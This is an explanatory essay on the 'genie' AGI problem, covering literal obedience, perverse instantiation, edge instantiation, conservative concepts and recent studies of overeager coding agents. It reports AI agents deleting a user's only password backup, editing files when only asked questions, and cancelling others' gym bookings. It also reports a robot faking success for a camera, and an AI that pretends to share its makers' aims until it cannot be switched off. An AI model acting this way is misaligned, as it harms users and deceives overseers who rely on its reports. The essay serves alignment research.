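# Genie AGI and the risk of harmful literal obedience

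## What is a genie AGI, and how can obeying an order cause harm?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work. In writing about AGI, a genie is an advanced AI that carries out one limited order at a time and then waits for the next. The term comes from a typology in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which compares the forms that a machine far cleverer than any person might take. Two others are the oracle, which only answers questions, and the sovereign, which acts in the world on its own, pursuing goals that may reach far into the future. Faced with malaria, an oracle would explain how to make a better vaccine, a genie would make a batch on request, and a sovereign would decide for itself whether to work on malaria. A sovereign's goals can also be modest. In *Superintelligence 15*, a set of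 reading-group notes on the book, Katja Grace counts an AI that works in an office and leaves the world alone as a sovereign.

Genies, oracles and sovereigns overlap more than their names suggest. A sovereign could have the goal of doing whatever people would have ordered a genie to do, and a clever enough genie could predict its next order. An oracle could give people instructions for producing a genie's result themselves. For Bostrom, the real difference is in the precautions each design permits. People can restrict an oracle to a text channel, but a genie has to act on the world, so it loses most of that protection and its makers must rely on limiting its goals.

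### The case for small orders

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives four reasons why small aims might help. First, a genie can ask its operator (the person or group that gives the orders and can stop the work) questions before and during the job. Second, its makers can limit its powers to what the job needs, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Third, the job ends after a limited amount of effort in a limited region of space and time. Fourth, a job is easier to describe than everything people value. "Cure cancer without the cure killing any patients" is hard to specify, but a complete account of right and wrong is surely harder.

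Each of these reasons depends on a condition. Questions help only if the AI notices that the order is ambiguous. Limits on its powers help only if someone works out how to impose them safely. The job ends only if further effort stops raising the score by which the AI ranks outcomes, which is harder to achieve than it sounds. Whoever commands a genie also faces the temptation to misuse it with every new order.

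Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* uses the stock example of a bounded order, painting all the cars on Earth pink. A safe genie would do only that. It would not fill the reachable universe with tiny pink cars, or paint everything pink in case some of it turned out to be a car. It would not use white paint under pink light because white paint is cheaper, or shoot people standing between the sprayer and the car. It would not build self-replicating machines that keep running after the last car is painted, and if it built any machines, an order to abort would have to stop them as well as the AI itself.

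Even showing an AI the goal requires care. If the operator holds a photograph of a pink car up to a webcam and says "do this", the AI receives only pixels, and the order could just as well mean "get more pink pixels in front of the camera". One commenter on the page recalls hearing about a small real example from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her group had shown a robot how to put a block into a slot and trained it to recognise success. The robot then held the block where it looked to the camera as if it were in the slot, though it was nowhere near. Adding information about the position of the robot's joints apparently fixed the problem. This failure was about as benign as they get, because the machine was weak and people were there to notice.

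### Getting what was asked for

Bostrom warns that a literal-minded genie might well kill its user and everyone else the first time it ran, before anyone could correct it, if it were powerful enough to gain a lead that nobody could overturn. He bases this warning on thought experiments about final goals, the things a system pursues for their own sake.

Suppose the goal is "make us smile". People think of jokes. The AI finds that it can paralyse human faces into permanent beaming smiles, which scores better than jokes do, because jokes wear off. So the programmers add a condition: make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles. The AI now stimulates the part of the motor cortex that controls those muscles. It has respected the new condition and the faces look the same as before. Dropping smiles altogether and asking for happiness leads to electrodes in the brain's pleasure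 centres, or, for a still higher score, to digital copies of people that replay one ecstatic minute for ever. Bostrom's name for this is perverse instantiation: satisfying a stated goal in a way that defeats the intention of those who stated it. (He allows that the AI may know quite well what they meant.)

John Danaher, writing for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, argues that competent programmers could miss such plans because innate and learned filters stop certain options from coming to mind. A machine may have no such filters. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) gives an example of this blind spot from biology. Some early biologists held that selection in favour of small populations would lead animals to restrain their breeding. When experimenters imposed that selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females.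 The biologists had not thought of this because it was not a solution they would have used themselves.

Yudkowsky's essay has become the standard telling of the genie problem, though it describes a device called the Outcome Pump rather than an AI. The pump contains a small time machine and resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The user can also weight outcomes by giving each one a different probability of a reset. If heads triggers a reset 99 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent, a fair coin comes up tails with odds of 99 to 1. The pump has no mind or malice, and simply makes outcomes more likely when the user has given them a lower probability of a reset.

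Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you are in a wheelchair and cannot go in. The pump does not accept instructions in English, so you hold up her photograph for its scanners to identify her. You then define a function that makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which makes a reset less likely because she is now far from the centre.

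The obvious fix is to rule out explosions by making a reset almost certain whenever the building's materials scatter too widely. The trapped woman then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. A longer fix might also rule out futures where the walls crumble, or where a rescue worker carries out her body after the fire has burnt out. The pump has a general safeguard as well, an Emergency Regret Button, which makes a reset almost certain in any future where the user presses it. This makes the user very unlikely to press the button, and in the story a burning beam crushes the user before they can reach it.

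All these patches fail for the same reason. The user rejects the explosion because it would kill their mother, but then bans only explosions, so every other way of killing her is still allowed. Even a request for her to be "alive and outside" would leave out much of what the user cares about, such as whether she is burnt, whether the rescue terrifies her, and whether a stranger dies in her place. It would also leave out that the user would accept the death of the family dog but would rather avoid it. The regret button is also a stand-in for what the user wants, even though it relies on the user's own reaction, because a person can fail to press a button for reasons other than contentment.

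### Why the results are extreme

Arbital's *Edge instantiation* argues that the problem is more systematic than vague wording, which better wording could fix. An AI that searches for the highest-scoring solution tends to find it at an edge of the space of solutions, among cases that people would hardly count as what they asked for. If the AI instead picked at random among the solutions that fit the order, it would often choose something ordinary.

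Bill Hibbard, an early writer on the problem, suggested training AIs on pictures of smiling people and giving them the goal of producing smiles. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would fill its surroundings with microscopic smiley faces. The volume of a face grows with the cube of its diameter, so the number of faces that a fixed volume of matter yields is inversely proportional to that cube. Shrinking the diameter from 20 centimetres, about the size of a human head, to 2 nanometres divides it by 10⁸ and multiplies the number of faces by 10²⁴. That factor comes from geometry, not from ambiguity in the word "smile", so an AI with this goal will make the tiny faces if its category of smiles is loose enough to include them.

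The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). A system that optimises a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them, will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the outcome may be very bad. In Hibbard's case, the objective includes the number of faces but omits their size and whether a person is attached, so the AI will accept any reduction in size to make one more face. Optimisation puts no pressure on an omitted variable that does not affect the score, but money, matter, time and human cooperation affect nearly every score.

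Russell's "often" is an important qualification. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts his claim as likely when the system maximises some of its k variables and so pushes them to values that would not arise naturally. The post treats the claim as less certain when the system only has to bring those variables to plausible values. This second case is the natural defence of a genie AGI, because its orders are supposed to have a point at which they are complete.

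Arbital tests defences against harmful obedience on the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a broom fetches water until the house floods. If an AI is ordered to fill a cauldron and its score rises with the amount of water, 4,000 buckets score higher than four, so a flood is to be expected. Limiting the AI to moving 50 kilograms of material fails if it uses that material to build helpers, which build more helpers and flood the workshop. The goal should therefore be bounded, with a score of 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so that no outcome can score higher than 1.

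The AI cannot be certain of success, so it ranks plans by expected score, which here equals the probability of success. An ordinary plan, pouring in four buckets and then stopping, might succeed with probability 0.999. A plan with a crowd of helper machines that keep refilling the cauldron, in case one breaks or somebody drains it, might reach 0.9999. A maximiser takes the second plan for the extra 0.0009, because it can keep trying to make success more certain even though the goal itself has an upper limit.

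A penalty for effort would reverse the choice. If the penalty for using helpers exceeds the penalty for the ordinary plan by more than 0.0009 on the same scale, the ordinary plan wins. Because no plan can succeed with a probability above 1, an extra penalty of more than 0.001 would rule out every more elaborate plan, however reliable. This suggests that the flooded workshop is not inevitable. But the definition of effort must include the work of helpers, and the 50-kilogram rule failed because it left that work out. The penalty also doesn't prevent harmful plans that take little effort. Bursting the water main above the workshop fills the cauldron quickly and with little work, so the penalty favours it. The penalty even discourages checking whether anyone is standing underneath, because checking takes effort.

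Bostrom reaches a similar result with paperclips. An AI told to make at least a million can always make more, in case it has miscounted. If told to make exactly a million, it can keep recounting them and build ever more computing hardware to look for mistakes in its own reasoning. Allowing a tolerance of a thousand either way doesn't help, because the AI is never completely certain that it is within the range. Bostrom also considers an AI that stops searching once it finds a plan with, say, a 95 per cent chance of success. It would accept a modest plan, but also an extravagant one if that came up first. Arbital adds that the extravagant plan can come up first simply because one stage of the AI's thinking ranks candidates by some score, such as how little disk space they use.

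### What has to be true for this to happen

The argument depends on three conditions and weakens if any of them fails. First, the AI must search widely and well among possible plans, because a weak genie would never find the fatal one. Second, its goal must leave out things people care about, which is likely if human values are many and hard to compress. A complete goal would rank the fatal plan last. Third, the AI must have no concern for the intention behind the order beyond what its makers managed to build in, because a genie with the right concern for intent would discard the plan. The deaths in Bostrom's version also require the machine to be so far ahead that nobody can interrupt it.

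How likely all this is together is unclear. Danaher sets out Bostrom's replies on the paperclips but admits to not knowing what to make of them, because it is hard to say what standard of possibility should apply to arguments about a machine nobody has seen. Present-day systems supply some evidence about the milder form. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan, September 2026) describes an AI agent that got someone into a full gym class by finding a way to cancel other people's reservations. This closely fits Russell's description, because the order left out a variable that stood in the way, the other members' bookings. A gym can put this kind of harm right. The case is evidence that moderate search and an incomplete goal are enough to produce the pattern, but we can't infer much from it about how bad the pattern gets when the search is much stronger.

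The people who developed the argument have drawn different conclusions from it. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky wrote, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He argued that people cannot foresee which of their values will matter to the path a genie takes, so a safe genie must share them all, and then there is no need to wish. In a May 2024 note, he insisted that the essay is about how much information human values contain, which affects what one would have to get a superintelligence to want. He said it does not claim that such a machine could not understand those values.

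Arbital is slightly more hopeful about small orders, suggesting that settling for a genie might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The two positions differ less than they appear to. The Outcome Pump searches every physically possible future, and in a search that broad, a partial list of values is bound to leave out something that matters. The later proposal restricts the search as well as the goal by having the AI avoid large effects of every kind, good or bad, and report those it cannot avoid. "Large" may be much simpler to convey than "harmful", but nobody has yet written down a measure of it that works, and a naive one might reward freezing the world in place.

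In the discussion under the entry, one participant thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that a sovereign is a lot harder to build safely than such a genie. Another thinks the distinction adds little safety and has a serious drawback, since a person must take part in every decision of any length. They disagree most sharply about how well an AI must be able to predict people. The first thinks an AI could make a burrito safely without being able to predict what people would think of the wider consequences. The second doubts that an AI could carry out instructions at all unless it could predict its user about as well as that would require.

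## Would a genie that understands its operator still act on the literal words?

The natural reply to these stories is that a superintelligence would know we did not mean that. Anyone can tell that "make us smile" is not a request for paralysed faces, so a machine far cleverer than people should too. Bill Hibbard gave this reply in 2006 to the story of the microscopic smiley faces, objecting that its AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet cannot distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face.

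*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes Hibbard with approval and develops the reply into a full argument. The title refers to an AI whose goal is to maximise human pleasure, so it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. Loosemore thinks this scenario is inconsistent, because the AI must be so intelligent that nobody can stop it and yet believe that benevolence might mean doing something to people violently against their will. He argues that we would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, so it is odd to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent.

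Loosemore traces the mistake to an assumption about design. The scenarios assume a machine that stores its knowledge and its goal as logical statements and picks the action with the highest expected score. He thinks they also assume that once the machine has reached a conclusion, no evidence can make it consider that its reasoning went wrong. He calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. But an intelligent machine would know that it is fallible, because it would know that abstract concepts have unclear edges, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it has to cut its searches short. The story works only if the machine replies "I don't care" when its programmers tell it that the drip plan came from such an error. Loosemore expects a machine with this contradiction to notice the problem and redesign itself.

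He prefers a design that satisfies many weak constraints at once, as neural networks do. A single badly worded goal then has much less influence, because everything else the system knows about the situation weighs against an absurd plan. He adds that nobody has built a human-level machine of the logical kind, while about seven billion people are working examples of the other kind.

The paper also defends a simple safeguard, code that compares the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this kind of check an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI seeking to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do that best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to check before acting would rewire their brains before asking. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a revised version of the paper, he replies that Yudkowsky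 had put efficiency above every other directive without saying so, and that a designer could rank it lower.

This is a fair answer to the story about rewiring. Rewiring a brain is an action, so a rule against acting without approval would forbid doing it unapproved, unlike a score that rises with approval. But someone still has to write the rule to cover everything it should, and the 50-kilogram limit in the cauldron example didn't.

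### Knowing and caring

Loosemore's opponents accept that an AI could understand what its operator meant and still act on the literal words, which he finds absurd. Danaher's IEET article quotes Bostrom, who grants that the AI may understand that we meant something else, but says its final goal is to make us happy, not to do what the programmers had in mind when they wrote the code. It will therefore care about their meaning "only instrumentally", as a means to its own goal. It might find out what they meant so that it can pretend to share their aim until it is too powerful for them to switch off. If so, a better grasp of the operator's intentions makes the genie more dangerous. The claim is also hard to test, because an obedient AI and a pretending one behave alike while people can still intervene. Danaher notes that assumptions of this kind significantly limit what we can know.

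*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* answers Loosemore's charge of contradiction with the same idea. In its account, the AI understands its programmers' protests and updates its beliefs, so it knows that they regard the goal as a mistake. It carries on because nobody programmed it to want what they want. The AI can accept that any of its beliefs might be false, as Loosemore wants, and still keep its goal, because a goal isn't a claim about the world that evidence could refute. This removes the contradiction, though it doesn't show that anyone would build such a machine.

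Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" argues that programmers can't make an AI care about their intentions just by telling it to "do what we mean" and leaving it to work out what that is. They have to write the instruction into an early, weak AI, the seed, which later improves itself into a superintelligence. The seed does not yet understand "what we mean", so the programmers have to give it criteria, which can only be as good as their own understanding. By the time the AI understands them better than they understand themselves, it already has its goal, and it will change that goal only if the goal itself gives it a reason to. Bensinger also doubts that "do what I mean" is a shortcut, because a machine that could turn any human sentence into a faithful rule might first need a full account of human values.

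This argument separates three easily confused things: understanding what the operator intends, having that intention as a goal, and being trained in a way that turns the understanding into the goal. A very capable AI will probably have the understanding, since it is a kind of knowledge, but it does not follow that the AI will also have the goal. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraception anyway. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes this comparison from a research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation most closely associated with these arguments. Soares similarly writes in *The Value Learning Problem* that, by default, a superintelligent machine will act as programmed, and the program may fit human intentions poorly.

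The hardest part to judge is whether training can make an AI pursue what it understands its operator to mean. Training corrects beliefs more reliably than goals. False beliefs about chemistry lead to wrong predictions, which cause trouble whatever the AI is trying to do, but an AI with the wrong goal can predict everything correctly, so its trainers will notice only if the goal leads to bad behaviour in the cases they examine. Developers of language models first train them to predict human writing and then reward responses that people approve of. A model that aims for approval will give the same responses as one that aims to do what the user means, wherever the people judging the responses can tell good from bad.

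The transfer may not have to be perfect. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that we should aim for an AI that follows instructions safely, and that this aim tolerates much more error than giving an AI long-term goals of its own. The AI's motivation to reject options for rogue behaviour matters most. That suits a genie well, but it would not have prevented the burst water main, which involved no rebellion.

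### How closely should a genie model its operator?

Arbital uses "do-what-I-mean" (DWIM) to mean acting on a model of what the operator wants or believes, and not only on the words of the order. DWIM comes in degrees, as an order to cure a patient's cancer can illustrate.

At the lowest level, the genie has no model of human intentions. It does not initially know that the operator wants the patient to survive, so it may propose a treatment that removes the cancer and kills the patient. The operator has to spot and reject every such plan and check each possible side effect separately.

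A genie at the level Arbital calls Do What You Don't Know I Dislike has some background knowledge of what people consider important, including health. If it plans to cut out the tumour, it will also plan to seal the blood vessels it cuts, because it expects the operator to prefer plans that leave the patient healthy. The operator still vets the plan, but with fewer rounds of questions.

A "Do What You Know I Understood" genie also models what the operator believes. Suppose the operator expects a drug only to shrink the tumour, but the genie predicts that it will also make the patient infertile. The genie reports this difference. This level is attractive because the genie does not need a view on whether infertility is bad.

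Under Do What I Know I Mean, the genie has a psychological model that predicts how people behave, which helps it infer what they want. It could build this model by reading a lot of online writing. It would guess that the operator wants the cancer cured because they care about the patient, and could use that guess to reject a cure that left the patient bedridden, even if nobody had told it that mobility matters.

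Do What I Don't Know I Mean goes beyond the operator's present wishes to what they would want if they knew more. The genie might notice that the tumour is growing so slowly that treatment would do more harm than good, and that the operator would withdraw the order on learning this. According to Arbital, the genie should then normally warn the operator, and should not act on its guess about the new order unless people trust its model a great deal.

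At the highest level, extrapolated volition, the genie does what the operator, or everyone, would have told it to do if they were as intelligent as the genie and better able to weigh arguments. Such an operator might not ask for a cancer cure at all. The actual order then has very little influence on what the genie does, and the genie is hard to tell apart from a sovereign.

Higher levels have drawbacks. If the model of the operator generates plans that people do not fully supervise, it amounts to a very complicated goal, which is harder to train and more likely to break. According to Arbital, this is less of a danger if the model only flags problems in plans that a simpler process has produced. An accurate model of people would also make it easier for the AI to deceive its programmers if something else went wrong. Even at the useful middle level, an AI that knows what its operator has failed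 to foresee could exploit it instead of reporting it. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might also have moral status, so running or deleting it could be wrong. Finally, an operator whose genie almost always guesses right may stop checking its guesses.

### Do language models refute the old argument?

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 already did roughly what its users meant. Barnett argued that October that researchers at MIRI should therefore think alignment easier than they used to. His argument concerned what MIRI called value identification, which he describes as specifying a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad. An AI's private understanding doesn't solve that problem, because the AI might lie or stay silent. But GPT-4 gave its judgements when asked, and Barnett thought they were close to an average person's. He expected that people would soon be able to use a later model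 as an adequate "human value function". He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI's researchers had predicted AIs would fail to understand them.

Barnett gives several pieces of evidence that MIRI had expected this to be hard. In a 2017 talk, for example, Nate Soares told the story of the flooding broom and called it "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty Soares named was that the broom's objective left out other things its master cared about. Barnett does not expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron. He also quotes Bensinger, who admits that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted such good language ability so early, before AI could match people in general science. This weakens the argument about the seed, because developers now have systems that understand a good deal of "what we mean" while people can still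 correct them.

Yudkowsky wrote in May 2024 that his 2007 essay was about what an AI would have to want, not what it could understand. This distinction is real. If giving an AI any goal at all is unreliable, giving it a large, detailed goal is harder than giving it a small one, however well the AI can describe that goal.

The essay's wording gives Yudkowsky a good case, because the mindless Outcome Pump cannot misunderstand anyone. But the essay also presents the user's problem as failing to ask for what they wanted. A plain request to a language model to get someone's mother out of a burning building now conveys most of what the user leaves unsaid, including that she should be alive, so Barnett is right that this obstacle has shrunk. One reviewer of his post also found it implausible to deny that the essay is a parable about AI. Yudkowsky is right that none of this settles what an AI will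 want, and Barnett grants that.

Barnett and his critics still disagree about how good the judgements have to be. Barnett thinks they only need to match an ordinary person's, because the 2007 essay refers only to the judgements that "you would make". Critics answer that "pretty good" is too low a standard for a powerful optimiser. They seem to be right if the AI searches for whatever outcome the function rates highest. A function can agree with people about a million ordinary outcomes and be badly wrong about a few strange ones, and such a search is likely to find the strange ones. Everyday conversations with GPT-4 did not test this. The objection is weaker if the function only screens a few modest plans from another source, because a small set is less likely to include a plan that it wrongly rates highly.

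A year later Barnett restated his point more narrowly. He recalled that around 2015, people who wrote about AI safety commonly imagined an AI that would take an assigned goal to its logical extreme, and he said that current language models usually don't treat instructions this way.

### How the agents of 2026 go wrong

Language models now work as agents that edit files and run commands, so their misreadings have consequences. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 500 scenarios in which an agent can finish a harmless task without overstepping, but has the opportunity to do something the user never authorised. One scenario is a casual request to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the last is an old-looking backup with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Sonnet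 4.6, deleted all five.

In a separate pilot set, each of 76 scenarios had two versions, identical except that one stated what the user consented to. When Claude Code ran the model GLM-4.6, removing this statement raised the share of runs with an out-of-scope action from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent. With Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 3.9 to 15.8 per cent. Qu and colleagues picked these scenarios by hand and treat the effect as an upper bound. In the main set, where four other features of the task also varied, the effect for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points.

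The software around the model made a bigger difference. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 per cent of the main scenarios inside Claude Code but in only 1.1 per cent inside OpenHands, an agent framework that prompts the user before continuing. OpenHands still completed slightly more of the tasks than the three other products in the study.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 real coding sessions off partway through. They had another AI continue each one in the user's place, asking questions such as why some code was slow but never asking for a change. Moonshot's Kimi K3 still changed files in 31 of the 100 runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When the simulated user asked DeepSeek V4 Pro how feasible something was, the model replied that it was fully feasible and that it had already implemented it.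 Before one of its edits, Kimi K3 reasoned that a question "might be inviting a solution".

Some of these edits were trivial. A human annotator checked ten runs and disagreed with the automated judge about three, each time because the agent had changed only comments, Markdown text or a context document. By the annotator's standard, only about 55 per cent of the flagged runs would count, though ten runs is a small sample for that estimate.

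A perfectly literal genie would have passed the questions test, because it would have answered and stopped. The agents that failed guessed at a wish behind the question and acted on it without asking. The deleted passwords are a less clear case, since "tidy up" taken literally might cover an old backup. The pilot result also partly resembles the older worry, because the agents respected written limits more often than unwritten ones.

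These results provide little evidence about whether a much stronger optimiser would follow instructions literally. Neither test required an agent to maximise some quantity, which is when extreme solutions are supposed to appear, so their absence here is only weak evidence that a stronger optimiser would avoid them. The tests also can't distinguish an agent that misjudged what the user wanted from one that judged correctly and went ahead anyway. They do show that a system can go wrong by acting on its idea of what people want, as well as by ignoring it. A cleverer genie should guess wrong less often, but it could also do far more based on one wrong guess before its operator noticed.

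## Can the genie be kept close to the examples it was shown?

The coding agents that changed files when asked a question had guessed too freely at what the user wanted. A genie could guess less if its operator showed it examples of what to make and it made something very similar. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* treats this as a problem of drawing a boundary around the approved examples. The boundary should follow a simple rule and admit as few other cases as possible.

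### Simple and small

Suppose someone has a category of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. At least four rules fit these examples.

| Rule | Numbers admitted from 1 to 30 | Numbers admitted from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 15 | 50 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 9 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 4 |

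Given the examples 3, 5, 13 and 19, an AI that prefers the simplest rule will settle on "all odd numbers". It will then accept −1, or 9 to the power of 999, which have little in common with the examples except being odd. Microscopic smiley faces would count as smiles for the same reason. A rule that accepts only the four examples excludes anything strange, but a genie with that rule could not make anything, because whatever it made would be new. Taylor et al. (2016) imagine a system that has scanned 10,000 screwdrivers. If its concept of a screwdriver is as narrow as possible, it may report that it can't make one, because it can't copy any of the originals to the precision of the scan. The rule "primes from 3 to 19" falls between these extremes, since it adds only 7, 11 and 17, which are much like the examples.

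Emma Borhanian, commenting on Arbital, doubted that a list of four numbers is more complex than a rule that needs the definition of a prime. This is a fair objection with so few examples. It weakens as examples accumulate, because each one lengthens the list but not the definition of a prime.

Some participants in the discussion under Arbital's entry thought that all this amounts to a simple classifier with a heavy penalty on false positives, meaning things it accepts but should have rejected. One proposed a formula that penalizes a false positive a hundred times as heavily as a false negative and adds a penalty for complexity. On the number example, this formula picks the wrong rule. All four rules label all seven numbers correctly, so none has any false positives. Only the complexity penalty remains, and it selects "all odd numbers", the widest of the four. Penalizing mistakes on unseen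 numbers would help, but nobody has labelled those. The penalty therefore has to depend on the size of the category, with the AI counting how many unseen cases each rule admits and treating every one as a possible mistake.

Psychologists have a similar idea about how people learn. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, define the size principle, which gives more weight to hypotheses that pick out fewer objects. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) uses it in a model of a game in which players infer a category from a few numbers. Given 2 and 8, the principle favours powers of two over even numbers.

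If someone picks examples at random from a category, each number in it has a chance of one divided by the category's size. Within the range 1 to 30, the four examples have a probability of 1/15⁴ under "all odd numbers" and 1/7⁴ under "primes from 3 to 19", so they support the primes about 21 times as strongly. They support the bare list of four numbers about nine times as strongly as the primes, so the AI will choose the primes only if it starts out thinking the list much less plausible than the primes. An operator doesn't pick examples at random, though, so a genie needs a separate reason to prefer small categories, and that reason is the harm a mistake could do.

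Counting possible examples is also harder when they aren't numbers, and there is no agreed way to count possible burritos or screwdrivers. Taylor et al. say it is unclear what a reasonable conservative concept would be, or whether such concepts form a natural kind.

### The sixth burrito

Arbital's main test case is an order for a burrito that is really a burrito and safe to eat. The operator shows the AI five approved burritos and five rejected items. An AI that learns the simplest rule has no reason to include "not poisonous" unless one of the rejected items was a poisoned burrito. If the operator includes one laced with botulinum toxin, the rule may still allow ricin, and after a second one laced with ricin, it may still allow radioactive iodine. A narrow rule, which allows only burritos similar to the approved ones, could make this list unnecessary. None of the approved burritos contained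 any of these poisons, so a burrito that contains one is unlike them, even if the operator never thought of that poison.

Keeping the AI close to its examples works only if it measures similarity in the right way. A fatal dose of botulinum toxin weighs less than a milligram, so a burrito poisoned with it is closer in weight and appearance to the approved burritos than a harmless one with extra beans is. The AI has to treat a trace of an unfamiliar protein as a large difference and extra beans as a small one. Five examples can't teach it that, so it would already need to know a good deal about food and people.

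The AI could ask the user when the examples leave real doubt. In an old machine-learning fable, a neural network was supposed to spot tanks hidden in a forest. Every photograph with a tank was taken on a sunny day and every photograph without one on a cloudy day, so the network learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Ideally, according to Arbital, an AI would notice that such photographs fit more than one concept and ask which one the user meant. Asking about borderline cases isn't enough, because the AI would show the user patches of medium brightness, the baffled user would answer "not tanks", and the AI would conclude that tanks need strong sunshine. A better check might be to generate random instances of the concept the AI has learned and look for anything that separates them from the real examples, a test that bright pictures with no tank should fail.

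A conservative AI that could not ask would accept only tanks in sunshine. A tank detector with this rule would miss every tank under cloud, but the rule would do no harm in a genie told to build a tank. A genie that builds things can reject good candidates as long as it can still find one it accepts.

### Looking like success

A safe burrito and a poisoned one can produce identical images, so the boundary has to enclose the causes of the images. Otherwise, a system can fail like the robot that held its block where it only appeared to be in the slot, a story the alignment researcher Paul Christiano passed on in a comment on Arbital. A narrower rule about camera images would not have helped, because the robot's image already resembled the approved ones. Joint data apparently helped because they contained information about where the block really was.

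Taylor et al. doubt that adding sensors will keep working as AIs become more capable. They describe a system that must put food in a room, while a camera, a scale and a person are used to check the result. The system might print a picture of a sandwich, put a rock of the right weight on the scale and trick the person. One remedy is to compare situations by what the system could observe later, since moving the camera would reveal that the sandwich is paper. But the system could also connect itself to a simulated world in which every later observation fits a real sandwich. They therefore suggest also comparing what it could have observed earlier, because just before entering the simulation it could still have seen the empty table. These ideas were a sketch that nobody had formalised when they wrote.

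### Cooking it the usual way

Conservative planning applies the same caution to methods. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them, because people usually do it that way, rather than build molecular machines to assemble one. In a video game, it would carry a box across the room on foot, as the human players did, even if it could fly.

Arbital presents keeping the genie close to approved examples partly as a backup in case other safeguards have faults. If a loophole in the measure of "large effects" allowed a plan to turn all matter into pink cars, the plan would probably still include a step unlike anything anyone has approved, such as taking stars apart for materials. When an unusual step is the best one available, the AI can refer it to the operator before acting, though this check is only as useful as the operator's judgement.

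This approach is weakest against harm done through ordinary actions. Cancelling a reservation is routine in a gym's booking system, and so is deleting files when someone asks for a tidy folder. A planner that compared only the type of action with past practice would have flagged neither the stolen gym place nor the lost passwords. To catch them, it would have had to check whose reservation it was cancelling and whether another copy of the password file existed.

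Arbital acknowledges that a conservative AI could still do harm. If its goal were to produce smiles, it might insist on real people feeling real pleasure, but then give them heroin because heroin is an existing drug. That would be better than turning everyone into tiny plastic faces, but most operators still wouldn't accept it.

### Loopholes inside the boundary

A powerful search may also find a dangerous case that counts as ordinary under the rule. This is edge instantiation again, within a smaller space. Arbital suggests a second test, which would reject a candidate if no other case inside the boundary shares some special property that the search was looking for. But every planned event is special because it was planned, so the test might reject everything.

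Christiano proposed having the AI make the thing most likely to be a burrito, instead of the most burrito-like thing. A reply on Arbital describes a case where the rejected examples were stale. The AI might then remove all staleness and keep going in that direction until it made something no person would eat. Or it might model the person labelling the examples and produce a weird object that looks to them as if it is certainly a burrito.

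A genie may be safer if it searches less hard for the best action. Taylor et al. describe quantilization, in which the AI starts with an ordinary range of actions and picks at random from the best 1 per cent. No action then becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the ordinary range, so the expected harm can rise at most a hundredfold. If one ordinary burrito in ten million is fatal, at most one in 100,000 of the genie's would be. A search for the single best burrito has no such limit. It is hard to find a range of actions that is safe to sample from and whose top 1 per cent will still accomplish the task.

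### Should caution be built in or learned?

Christiano (2016) doubts that anyone needs to design this caution by hand. He supposes that some process can reliably identify burritos, given enough time. A learner that can form the concept "definitely a burrito" will earn the most reward by making burritos that fit it, so it will become conservative on its own. Yudkowsky asked whether this assumes a rating machine that the AI can't seize and that knows about every poison. Christiano replied that the rating machine may need to be only modestly more powerful than the AI. If it inspects 1 per cent of the burritos, it can use 50 times as much computing on each as the AI did, and inspection will still take only half as much computing as production. He wasn't sure of this, and called it the biggest open problem for his approach.

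They also disagree about what experiments can settle. Christiano considers it an empirical question which safety problems learning can solve, and notes that hand-coded solutions have a poor record in AI. Yudkowsky's worry, in the exchange on Arbital, is that the answer may not arrive "before the mission-critical stage". If a simple learner misbehaves, an optimist can say that a better predictor would not. If it behaves well, a pessimist can say that its test problems were just like its training problems. (Yudkowsky had no objection to trying both approaches in parallel.)

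Christiano's side looks stronger for crude harms. Arbital's *Act based agents* says that an AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed. This argument is less reassuring about a poison that neither the AI nor its judge has recognised.

### Penalising the unfamiliar

Developers of language models face a small version of this problem. They may have a model write many answers and keep the one that a second model, the reward model, scores highest. Optimising for the score can select answers of a kind that was rare or absent in the reward model's training data, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

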